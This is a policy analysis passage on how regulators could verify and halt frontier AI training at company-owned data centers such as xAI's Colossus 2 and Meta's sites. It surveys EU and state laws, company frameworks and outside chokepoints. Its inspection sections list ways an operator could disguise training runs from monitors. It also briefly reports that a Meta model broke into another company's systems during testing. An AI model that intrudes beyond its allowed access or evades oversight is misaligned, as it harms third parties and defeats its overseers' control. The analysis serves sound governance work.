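The uncertainty about power makes little difference here, because Colossus 2 could have passed 10²⁶ operations in less than a week whether it had 680 megawatts in June or 1,320. The assumed efficiency matters about as much. At the lower rate used for Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud customer, the June run would take five days instead of three. But Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which could roughly halve all the times in the table.

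Even a 100-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Epoch AI is most likely to miss sites below that size, so a developer might be able to train a reportable model at a data center that no public database lists.

These times are lower limits because they assume that every chip works on the same run. SpaceX's tenants use many of the chips at Colossus 2, and xAI needs others to serve Grok. If only a quarter of the chips were free for training, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three months. Outsiders cannot tell from the power estimate alone how many chips are working on a single run.

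### What are the machines doing?

Satellite images can fail to show that a cluster has changed hands. In May 2026, Anthropic took over Colossus 1 and its roughly 230,000 chips from another developer. The June 15 entry in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* noted no major change at the data center since February, only some solar panels next to it.

Colossus 2 is harder to interpret because several companies use it at once. A chip that draws two kilowatts gives off the same heat whether it is training Grok, running a job for Anthropic or answering a user's question. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even when its other figures are sound.

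Changes in power use might reveal more than a single image. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, with short dips when the software saves a copy of the model. Demand from users usually rises and falls over the day. At a site where one company does one kind of work, an electricity meter might show the difference.

At Colossus 2, however, the tenants' loads are mixed together. ServerNews also counted 1,377 Tesla Megapack batteries there, which could smooth out fluctuations before they reached an outside meter. A developer can fill hours of low demand with experiments, and reinforcement learning can look much like serving users.

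Financial reports are no more informative about the work. SpaceX's third-quarter filing gives its largest customers' shares of revenue but not their names, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. When xAI trains Grok on SpaceX's machines, no outside customer pays rent, so the training does not show up as revenue. The same is true of Meta's work on its own campuses.

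### What could an inspector measure inside?

An inspector with access to the site could read the owner's logs, measure network traffic, collect signed records from the chips or repeat part of a training run. Reading logs could begin almost at once, but signed records of training would need new chip functions and much more testing.

#### Usage logs

The owner of a large cluster already logs which chips worked on which job, because it needs that record to share the machines among its teams. An inspector would need permission to read the log and someone to explain what the jobs were.

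The owner could alter the log before the inspector arrived. To guard against this, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log every hour, which is a short code calculated from the log's text. Any later change to the text would produce a different code. The regulator could not reconstruct the log from the code, so the details would stay confidential until an inspection.

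This would stop a company from rewriting its log later, but not from making false entries. Power readings would expose some false entries. If the log listed 200,000 busy chips as idle, the site would use up to 400 megawatts more than the log implied. But if the company recorded a training run as serving, the power readings might look normal.

#### Network monitoring

Training and serving differ more clearly in their network traffic. Nvidia's current systems put 72 chips in a rack. One rack, or a small group of them, can usually serve a finished model, and the questions and answers passing in and out contain little data. A training run across thousands of racks has to combine results from all of them, typically after every step. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, that means about 810 gigabytes each time. Counters on the cables between groups of racks could measure this traffic without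 reading its contents.

The same counters might help to identify reinforcement learning. The machines that generate text for such a run often need updated copies of the model, whereas those that serve users may keep the same model for weeks. Repeated transfers of hundreds of gigabytes would suggest that the model was still being trained. A developer trying to avoid notice could compress the updates, send them less often or add meaningless traffic to both kinds of work.

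The owner would have to give the inspector a map of its network and allow the installation of counters that its own engineers could not adjust. Heim and colleagues described experiments in which model designs were recognized with 95 percent accuracy. That is encouraging, but catching an owner who is trying to disguise a training run is harder.

Even with 95 percent accuracy, most of the software's flags would be false alarms if reportable training runs are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 large jobs in a quarter, and ten are reportable. The software would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs by mistake. An inspector could check 60 jobs against the logs, so the method may help decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

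#### Signed records from chips

The chips could also produce records that the owner cannot easily change. The manufacturer would give each chip a secret digital key, which the chip would use to sign a record of its operations, perhaps including a fingerprint of the model in its memory. An inspector could then check the signature to see whether anyone had altered the record.

Part of the technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 and later data center chips can sign a report on their own firmware and security settings, which lets a cloud customer check a machine before sending it private data. That report does not include a history of training runs. Nvidia would have to develop the extra functions, and the owner would have to install them and keep them switched on.

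The owner also keeps the chips in its own building, where it can take them apart or attach equipment to them. Researchers with physical access have broken similar protections on server processors. A regulator would therefore need tamper-evident seals or unannounced inspections before it could put much trust in the signatures.

#### Repeating part of a run

An inspector could check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. The inspector would choose two consecutive copies and train the earlier one on the data the developer claims to have used. The result should be very close to the later copy, though not identical, because large clusters do not always add up numbers in the same order.

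Repeating 1 percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the September fleet at Colossus 2 about 35 minutes. The owner would have to give the inspector access to the saved models, the training data and enough chips, but all of this could stay inside the building. Researchers have tried versions of the method on small models, and others have found ways to forge the records that some versions use. No one appears to have tested it on a frontier training run.

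The method can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it cannot find a run the owner never declared. To rule out undeclared runs, an inspector would need records for almost every chip. If the records omitted 5 percent of the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, those 27,500 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

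## What must Meta and xAI do as developers, whoever supplies the computing?

Meta trained Muse Wonder, the model it released on October 12, 2026, at its own Prometheus data center, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). A customer check would have missed that training run because no cloud company billed Meta for the chips. Meta still had duties under California and European Union laws because it had made the model and put it into use. New York and Illinois will add more duties from January 1, 2027.

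None of these four laws exempts a company that owns its machines. They cover things a cloud provider cannot see, such as safety tests, accidents and the protection of a finished model against theft. But regulators get most of this information from the developer, including any figure for the computing it used.

### The EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The 550,000 chips that Musk counted at Colossus 2 in September could perform that many operations in about six hours.

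A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware from attack. It must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including how much computation the training took, a figure California's law does not require.

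Meta and xAI both fall under these rules. The largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was already over the threshold, but it has a transition period because Meta released it before the duties began on August 2, 2025. Meta's later Muse models and the Grok models xAI has released since that date have no transition period.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, suggested that Meta could avoid some of the paperwork by letting anyone download Muse Wonder. But the exemption for openly released models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explained, citing the Commission's guidance. Meta seems to have decided against an open release anyway, since The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reported that the model would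 be closed.

The Act is less clear about models that only the developer's own staff use. Most of its duties apply to models placed on the EU market. The preamble says the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, but a company could argue that a model it never offered to anyone was never placed on the market.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Meta could be fined up to $3 billion for every $100 billion of its annual revenue. For xAI, the maximum depends on whether SpaceX's revenue counts. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $1.75 billion for all of SpaceX and about half that for its AI business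 alone.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

#### The code of practice

Developers can also follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the companies that signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. xAI said it was signing because it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

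Meta did not sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta therefore has the same duties as xAI but may have to do more to prove that it has met them.

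### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. SpaceX's AI business alone had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025, and Meta's revenue is far higher.

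Both companies clearly have enough revenue to be covered, so coverage depends on whether each has trained a large enough model. xAI (2025) stated in its December framework that it complied with the California law, which suggests that it considers itself covered. Meta almost certainly passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with Muse Wonder unless it used little of Prometheus, since the whole campus could perform that many in less than five days.

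Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework each year explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card or model card, the summary developers often issue with a new model, can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

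There is no public report for models used only inside the company. But the framework has to cover internal use and the security of unreleased models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. The developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. In three months, the September fleet at Colossus 2 could complete more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

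Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts these reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). From 2027, the state will publish anonymized annual summaries of the incidents, so readers may learn of an incident without learning whether it happened at Meta or xAI.

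New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in most respects. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes its scope as models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The law would probably cover an unreleased model used by Meta's engineers in New York, but it might not cover one that xAI kept on its machines in Memphis if nobody in New York used it.

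The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The other two states have no close equivalent. The office might be able to ask developers to report training compute in a standard format, though a developer could challenge its authority. The office can also accept a federal law or federal guidance as a substitute for its own incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

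Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists whistleblower protections and disclosures to the state among the parts that start in 2027.

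Illinois will also require faster incident reports than California. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also send the agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Models used only inside the company | Highest penalty | Start |
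|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; test; document; report serious incidents | Unclear | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | Covered by the framework and by summaries to the state | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
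| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on large developers | Much as in California, with a new state office | Probably covered if used in New York | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers; audit above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents; annual outside audit | Covered by summaries to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

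Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for the New York penalty. All three state penalties are small for these companies. In April, Meta forecast capital spending of at least $125 billion for 2026, which is $3 million about every 13 minutes. A company that wanted to hide a model would worry more about publicity or the EU than about these penalties.

### What the two companies have published

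In April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier safety framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. The old framework applied to models that surpassed the most advanced ones available, so a model that only matched its rivals could fall outside it. The new one also covers models likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in any of these areas, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

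Meta has also made its risk thresholds much easier to reach, but loosened its prescribed response when a model reaches them. Under the old framework, a model crossed a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. It now does so if it could "substantially contribute" to one. The response to critical risk has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations," and the response to high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." In both cases, Meta can go ahead if it judges that its safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.

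Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, makes that judgment, or the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, does. Wang also leads the effort to build the models, so he has an interest in releasing them.

Meta sets some numerical standards that outsiders can hold it to. In one example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum drops to 40 percent when testers use known tricks to get around the safeguards, so a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60 percent of those attempts and still pass. Meta may set a stricter limit for more capable models.

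Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release. The reports cover test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model, but the framework doesn't require Meta to disclose how much computing it used. Meta publishes a new report when an update takes substantially more computing than the last reported version, but only Meta can tell when that has happened, because it estimates each model's computing needs internally.

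On some points, the reports are more informative than the framework requires. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests behind the company's decision to launch the first Muse model, whose remaining risk Meta rated as acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model work together, which Meta gave the same risk ratings. By July, Meta was reporting a higher level of risk before safeguards. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), that model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and Meta released it after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient.

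Meta released Muse Wonder with a model card and promised that a fuller safety report would follow soon. Meta wrote in the card that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but that the remaining risk with them was moderate or lower. The card may be enough to meet California's requirements, but people could use the model before anyone outside Meta could read the full evidence for the risk rating.

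xAI's published thresholds have become vaguer. xAI (2025) described quantitative thresholds in its August framework, and it still did so in the December version. On June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) issued a new framework organized around the four risks in the EU code's safety chapter, which adds harmful manipulation to the three that Meta covers. It contains no numerical risk limits and no figures for training compute. xAI commits to releasing a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable," but an outsider has no number against which to check that decision.

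The June framework does have a wider scope. xAI applies it during training as well as after release, and promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. xAI may run smaller evaluations in between, for example when it updates a model. Yearly assessments are infrequent for a company that could train several large models in a month, although xAI also requires evaluation before public release.

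Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its grades reflect a point of view. Still, the ranking is a reason not to read much into signatures, because Meta placed higher despite having signed nothing, while xAI had signed part of the EU code.

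### Government tests and the White House accord

The EU can insist on evaluating a model. American and British government institutes have generally tested models under voluntary agreements, which let the developer decline or choose what to hand over.

Neither company's framework requires a government test before release. Meta plans to use outside experts where it considers this appropriate, and notes that some kinds of catastrophic risk can only be assessed properly with government officials, who have the necessary knowledge. xAI mentions government agencies among the trusted parties that might get access to a model's full functions. This access would make the agencies users of the model, with no particular duty to examine it.

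On September 29, 2026, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing an accord with President Trump at the White House. They accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If the companies comply, they could have an external auditor before Illinois requires one in 2028. But an audit's value would depend on what the auditor was allowed to see, and a company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

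Zuckerberg thinks each AI company should be responsible for the safety of its models, The Irish Times reported after the release of Muse Wonder. The accord largely follows that view, because it relies on the companies to supervise themselves.

### Enforcement and incidents

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined Meta or xAI under these four laws. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the EU was still collecting information.

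The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of companies had to answer questions about safety, security and outside testing. More than 30 others had not published summaries of their training data and had to explain why their practices complied with the rules. Arab 48 described the 30-odd replies as being about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account separates the two groups. The Commission has not named the recipients but confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models, so Meta and xAI may be among them.

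A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the information is inadequate. A cloud provider would have less power over a customer, whose code and data it normally promises not to inspect.

xAI's most serious known case falls under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, 2026.

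X had been required to assess the risks of its own services and had filed three annual reports. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built Grok into the platform. She argues that the company should not be able to choose which services its assessments cover. The same problem could arise under the AI laws if a developer left an internal model out of its reports. The public might never see such a model, whereas it could see Grok on X.

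In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during testing. A month earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower, though the model that broke in may not have been Muse Spark 1.1.

California's SB 53 probably would not require a report of every such break-in. The law covers deaths and injuries from a model that is out of control or whose weights someone has stolen. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model entered another company's network but hurt nobody and did modest damage, the incident would probably qualify only on that last ground.

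A customer check would not have caught the break-in either, since an invoice doesn't show whether a customer spent an hour of computing on attacking a company or answering questions. But a cloud provider might have heard about it from the victim, who could have traced the attack to the provider's network addresses and complained. The provider would then have asked its customer for an explanation. When a developer runs the test on its own network, the complaint goes straight to the developer.

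### Is the developer's own account enough?

There is a good case that these duties make a separate record of compute unnecessary for companies as well known as Meta and xAI. The customer check was designed partly to find out who was training frontier models, and it is already public knowledge that these two are. A second count of operations would mostly confirm that they had trained another large model. Regulators need to know whether the model can help someone make a weapon and whether its safeguards work, which they cannot learn from a count of chip-hours.

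Developers also have reasons to tell the truth. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Many engineers work on a large training run, so a manager who wanted to conceal one would have to trust all of them to keep quiet. Once a model is released, outsiders can test it and compare the results with the company's report.

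This reasoning is much weaker for a model that the company uses only internally. Suppose xAI trains a new model at Colossus 2 and uses it for six months to speed up its own research. California should receive a summary of any risk assessment. If no summary arrives, the state can't tell whether xAI had no such model, hadn't assessed it, or chose not to report it. Customers and independent testers can't help because they have never used the model. An independent record showing that a large part of the site had spent three weeks on one job would at least give the state a reason to ask xAI about it.

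Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how its developer counts the computing used to train it. If xAI classified part of a new model's training as serving users, the total could fall below the threshold in California and New York, though probably not below the EU's. xAI would still be a frontier developer because of its earlier models, but it might not have to report on the new one.

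Even an accurate count would miss capable models that fall below the thresholds because training has become more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could match Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, with less than a tenth of the computing. Meta's framework partly addresses this by covering models based on their capabilities as well as the computing used to train them, but Meta decides which models meet the capability test.

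The existing duties seem adequate for models that Meta and xAI release, provided that regulators read the reports and sometimes check them. For models that stay inside the company, regulators need some evidence from someone other than the developer. Customer checks cannot provide that evidence when a company uses its own machines. If companies had to report large clusters, regulators would know how much computing each company had, but not what it was used for.

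The Illinois audit may be the most practical place to start. An auditor checking a company's statements about internal use could ask for a list of the largest jobs run on its clusters that year and compare it with the models the company has declared. Under SB 315 the auditor checks compliance, and the state could clarify before 2028 that this includes checking that the list of declared models is complete.

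## Who outside the company could halt a training run on its own machines?

A developer that rents its machines can lose access to them if the owner ends the contract. SpaceX, for example, can end its Colossus contracts on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and Anthropic would then have to move its work elsewhere. No outside company can do this to xAI, which trains Grok on machines it runs itself, or to Meta when it trains its Muse models on its own campuses. But both developers need outsiders for chips, electricity, permits and money, and some of those outsiders could slow a training run or, in rare circumstances, stop one.

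Musk has also claimed that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" from Anthropic "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). He didn't define harm, and Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. Without one, SpaceX would have to give 90 days' notice, which is enough time for Anthropic to complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations on Colossus 1.

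There is no sign that SpaceX has used either right. Other providers have cut off customers much faster, though not over AI training. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its servers over violent posts.

We can compare this power with those of other outsiders by asking what would trigger each, how fast it would work, whether its holder could lawfully use it because a model seemed dangerous, and whether anyone has ever used it for that reason.

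### Chip sellers

American companies can generally choose their customers, so Nvidia could refuse to supply SpaceX or Meta on safety grounds if no contract or competition law prevented it. It does not appear to have refused any American developer on those grounds. A refusal would lose Nvidia some of its largest sales and, in SpaceX's case, hurt a company in which it owns shares.

A refusal to supply chips would stop only future deliveries. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so those already installed would keep working. If a tenth of the 550,000 chips that Musk counted at Colossus 2 in September failed within a year and xAI couldn't replace them, the remaining 495,000 would need about 2.7 days for 10²⁶ operations, instead of 2.4. A chip embargo could delay a cluster's expansion for years without halting any run on the chips already there.

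American export controls on chips do little inside the country. A seller may need a license to ship advanced chips abroad, and a foreign buyer may need one to pass them on. The rules also cover some transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. But an ordinary sale by Nvidia to xAI in Tennessee or Meta in Louisiana is not an export, so the Commerce Department has no license to withhold. The department could not make domestic sales depend on safety unless Congress passed a new law.

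### Electricity and the Hyperion approvals

A utility could in principle halt a training run faster than anyone else outside the company, because a data center that loses grid power stops once its batteries and backup generators run out. But utilities generally have to serve customers who pay and follow the rules. They can disconnect a customer for nonpayment or cut its supply to protect the grid, but they have no general right to cut off a customer just because they object to what its computers are doing.

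State commissions regulate many utilities. In August 2025, for example, Louisiana's Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, approved three gas plants that the utility Entergy wanted to build for Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta signed a 15-year contract connected to the plants. One plant has since exceeded its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*).

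Entergy applied in March 2026 to build seven more power plants for an expansion next to Hyperion. WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026) put the plan's total cost, including transmission lines, at $21.37 billion. A Meta subsidiary called Evest would buy the power under a 20-year contract. The seven plants would have a combined capacity of 5,278 megawatts and start running in 2030 and 2031, according to Biz New Orleans' *Data Center Boom Raises New Pollution Concerns*.

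Entergy asked the commission to use a fast-track procedure that commissioners had adopted in December 2025. Commissioner Davante Lewis told WWNO that the proposal went on the agenda only 48 hours before the December vote, and that members received the text minutes before voting. On April 15, 2026, the commission voted 4 to 1 to review the seven plants in under eight months. It also waived competitive bidding and the usual independent recommendation from an administrative law judge, according to WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026).

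The reported arguments were about speed, cost and the risk to other customers, not the models Meta might train. If the commission finds an investment "prudent," Entergy can recover the cost through customers' bills, and customers could still be paying for the plants after Meta's contract ends. Entergy says Meta will pay for the plants and the agreement will benefit other customers by about $2.65 billion over two decades, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*.

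On August 12 the commission also voted 3 to 1 against making Meta document its need for power, WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reported. Advocacy groups had subpoenaed evidence on jobs, economic effects and electricity demand, and an administrative law judge had recommended that Meta provide it. Meta objected that the information was irrelevant and could reveal proprietary technology. The day before the vote, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that an Entergy vice president wrote or suggested changes to commission motions that favored Meta and the carmaker Hyundai.

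Opponents sued on November 9, arguing that the commission had adopted the fast track without telling the public. On December 2 they asked a judge to block the final vote, due on December 16 (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

The dispute doesn't appear to have stopped work at Hyperion. If the commission rejected the seven plants, Meta would still have the three approved ones, which total about 2.2 gigawatts. At the power per chip estimated for Colossus 2, including cooling, that could run more than 700,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. The vote couldn't interrupt a Muse training run this winter, though it could limit the size of Meta's clusters in the 2030s.

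### The gas turbines at Memphis

xAI depended less on a utility because it generated much of its own electricity, but this brought it under air pollution law. A company that builds a large source of pollution normally needs a permit first. The permit authority looks at emissions, pollution controls and local air quality.

The utility in Memphis could not supply power to Colossus 1 fast enough. The head of the utility told the city council that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem." An anonymous compilation of official documents, *xAI Colossus Memphis*, lists 50 megawatts of grid power by August 2024 and approval for another 150 that November. The computing equipment alone eventually needed 340 megawatts.

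xAI made up the shortfall with gas turbines mounted on trailers. It ran as many as 35 that the civil rights organization NAACP said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

The Shelby County Health Department had treated temporary turbines as exempt from its permit rules. *xAI Colossus Memphis* reports that the department issued a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, more than a year after the first turbines appeared in satellite images. The NAACP and a local group appealed two weeks later. In December, when xAI had been using the site for more than a year, the county's pollution board dismissed the appeal 6 to 1 because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board never decided whether those turbines had needed permits.

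### The same dispute at Southaven

xAI repeated the approach for Colossus 2. Its subsidiary MZX Tech put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from the data center. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator told xAI that it would need no permits because the turbines would sit on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. The company installed at least 27 between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint.

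In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that large turbines of this kind need permits, as the Southern Environmental Law Center noted in a press release (SELC, 2026). Nearly two weeks later, a reporter's thermal drone images showed unpermitted turbines still running (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*).

Mississippi then used its permit procedure to approve a permanent plant with 41 turbines on March 10. A spokesperson said the draft permit "met all legal and technical requirements." Hundreds of residents had attended hearings, and all of them opposed the project, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026).

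The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce it in court. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would shut down the turbines while the case continued. The complaint estimated that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP's later figure is more than 5,000 tons, probably mostly because the number of turbines had grown to 69.

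In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security" (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). A Pentagon official said the military relied on a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). In July the EPA's administrator backed the request to dismiss the case, although his agency had said in January that such turbines needed permits.

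State regulators let xAI replace its turbines gradually instead of ordering a shutdown. xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027 and switch to the permitted plant, which will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). When the permanent turbines fell behind schedule, the regulator let xAI run some of the temporary ones for five months beyond their original 12-month limit.

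The federal court, however, has let the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines continue. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the Justice Department to join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit, writing that the court did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources." The state had told xAI that they were exempt, but its view did not bind the court.

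These rulings let the case continue without ordering xAI to stop. At the end of October, Brown still had not ruled on the injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The NAACP had requested it 177 days earlier. At the speed estimated for June, Colossus 2 could have completed more than 50 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in those 177 days.

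Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10. There is no sign that a court has since ruled on the injunction, or that the dispute has ever interrupted training at either Colossus site.

#### What an injunction could do

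An injunction could still have a large effect. The 495 megawatts in the complaint is about 38 percent of the power that the whole Colossus 2 facility probably needed in June. If xAI had lost that much, the remaining power could have run about 270,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about five days. Epoch AI believed that the temporary turbines could support most of the site's computing equipment, so an order against all of them might have shut down nearly the whole site. Such an order will matter less as permanent turbines come into service.

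xAI would also decide which work to cut. It could keep training Grok and turn off the chips that serve its users, or take power from tenants if their contracts allowed it. A judge who wanted to halt a particular training run would need to order that directly, and the Clean Air Act gives no reason to do so.

National security could also matter again. Brown dismissed it when deciding whether the government could end the lawsuit, but a judge considering an injunction must weigh the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, despite possible harm to whales, partly because it gave great weight to military readiness.

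Fines would be easier for xAI to absorb. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day for each of the 69 turbines, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. SpaceX's AI business took in roughly $82 million a day in the third quarter.

### Landlords, chip owners and lenders

Valor, which leases chips to xAI, could presumably demand them back if xAI stopped paying. But SpaceX, whose board includes Valor's founder, guarantees the payments. After a default, American commercial law lets a creditor repossess equipment without a court order only if it can do so peacefully. Removing thousands of liquid-cooled servers from a guarded building against the owner's wishes would almost certainly require a court order, and the chips could keep running during the dispute.

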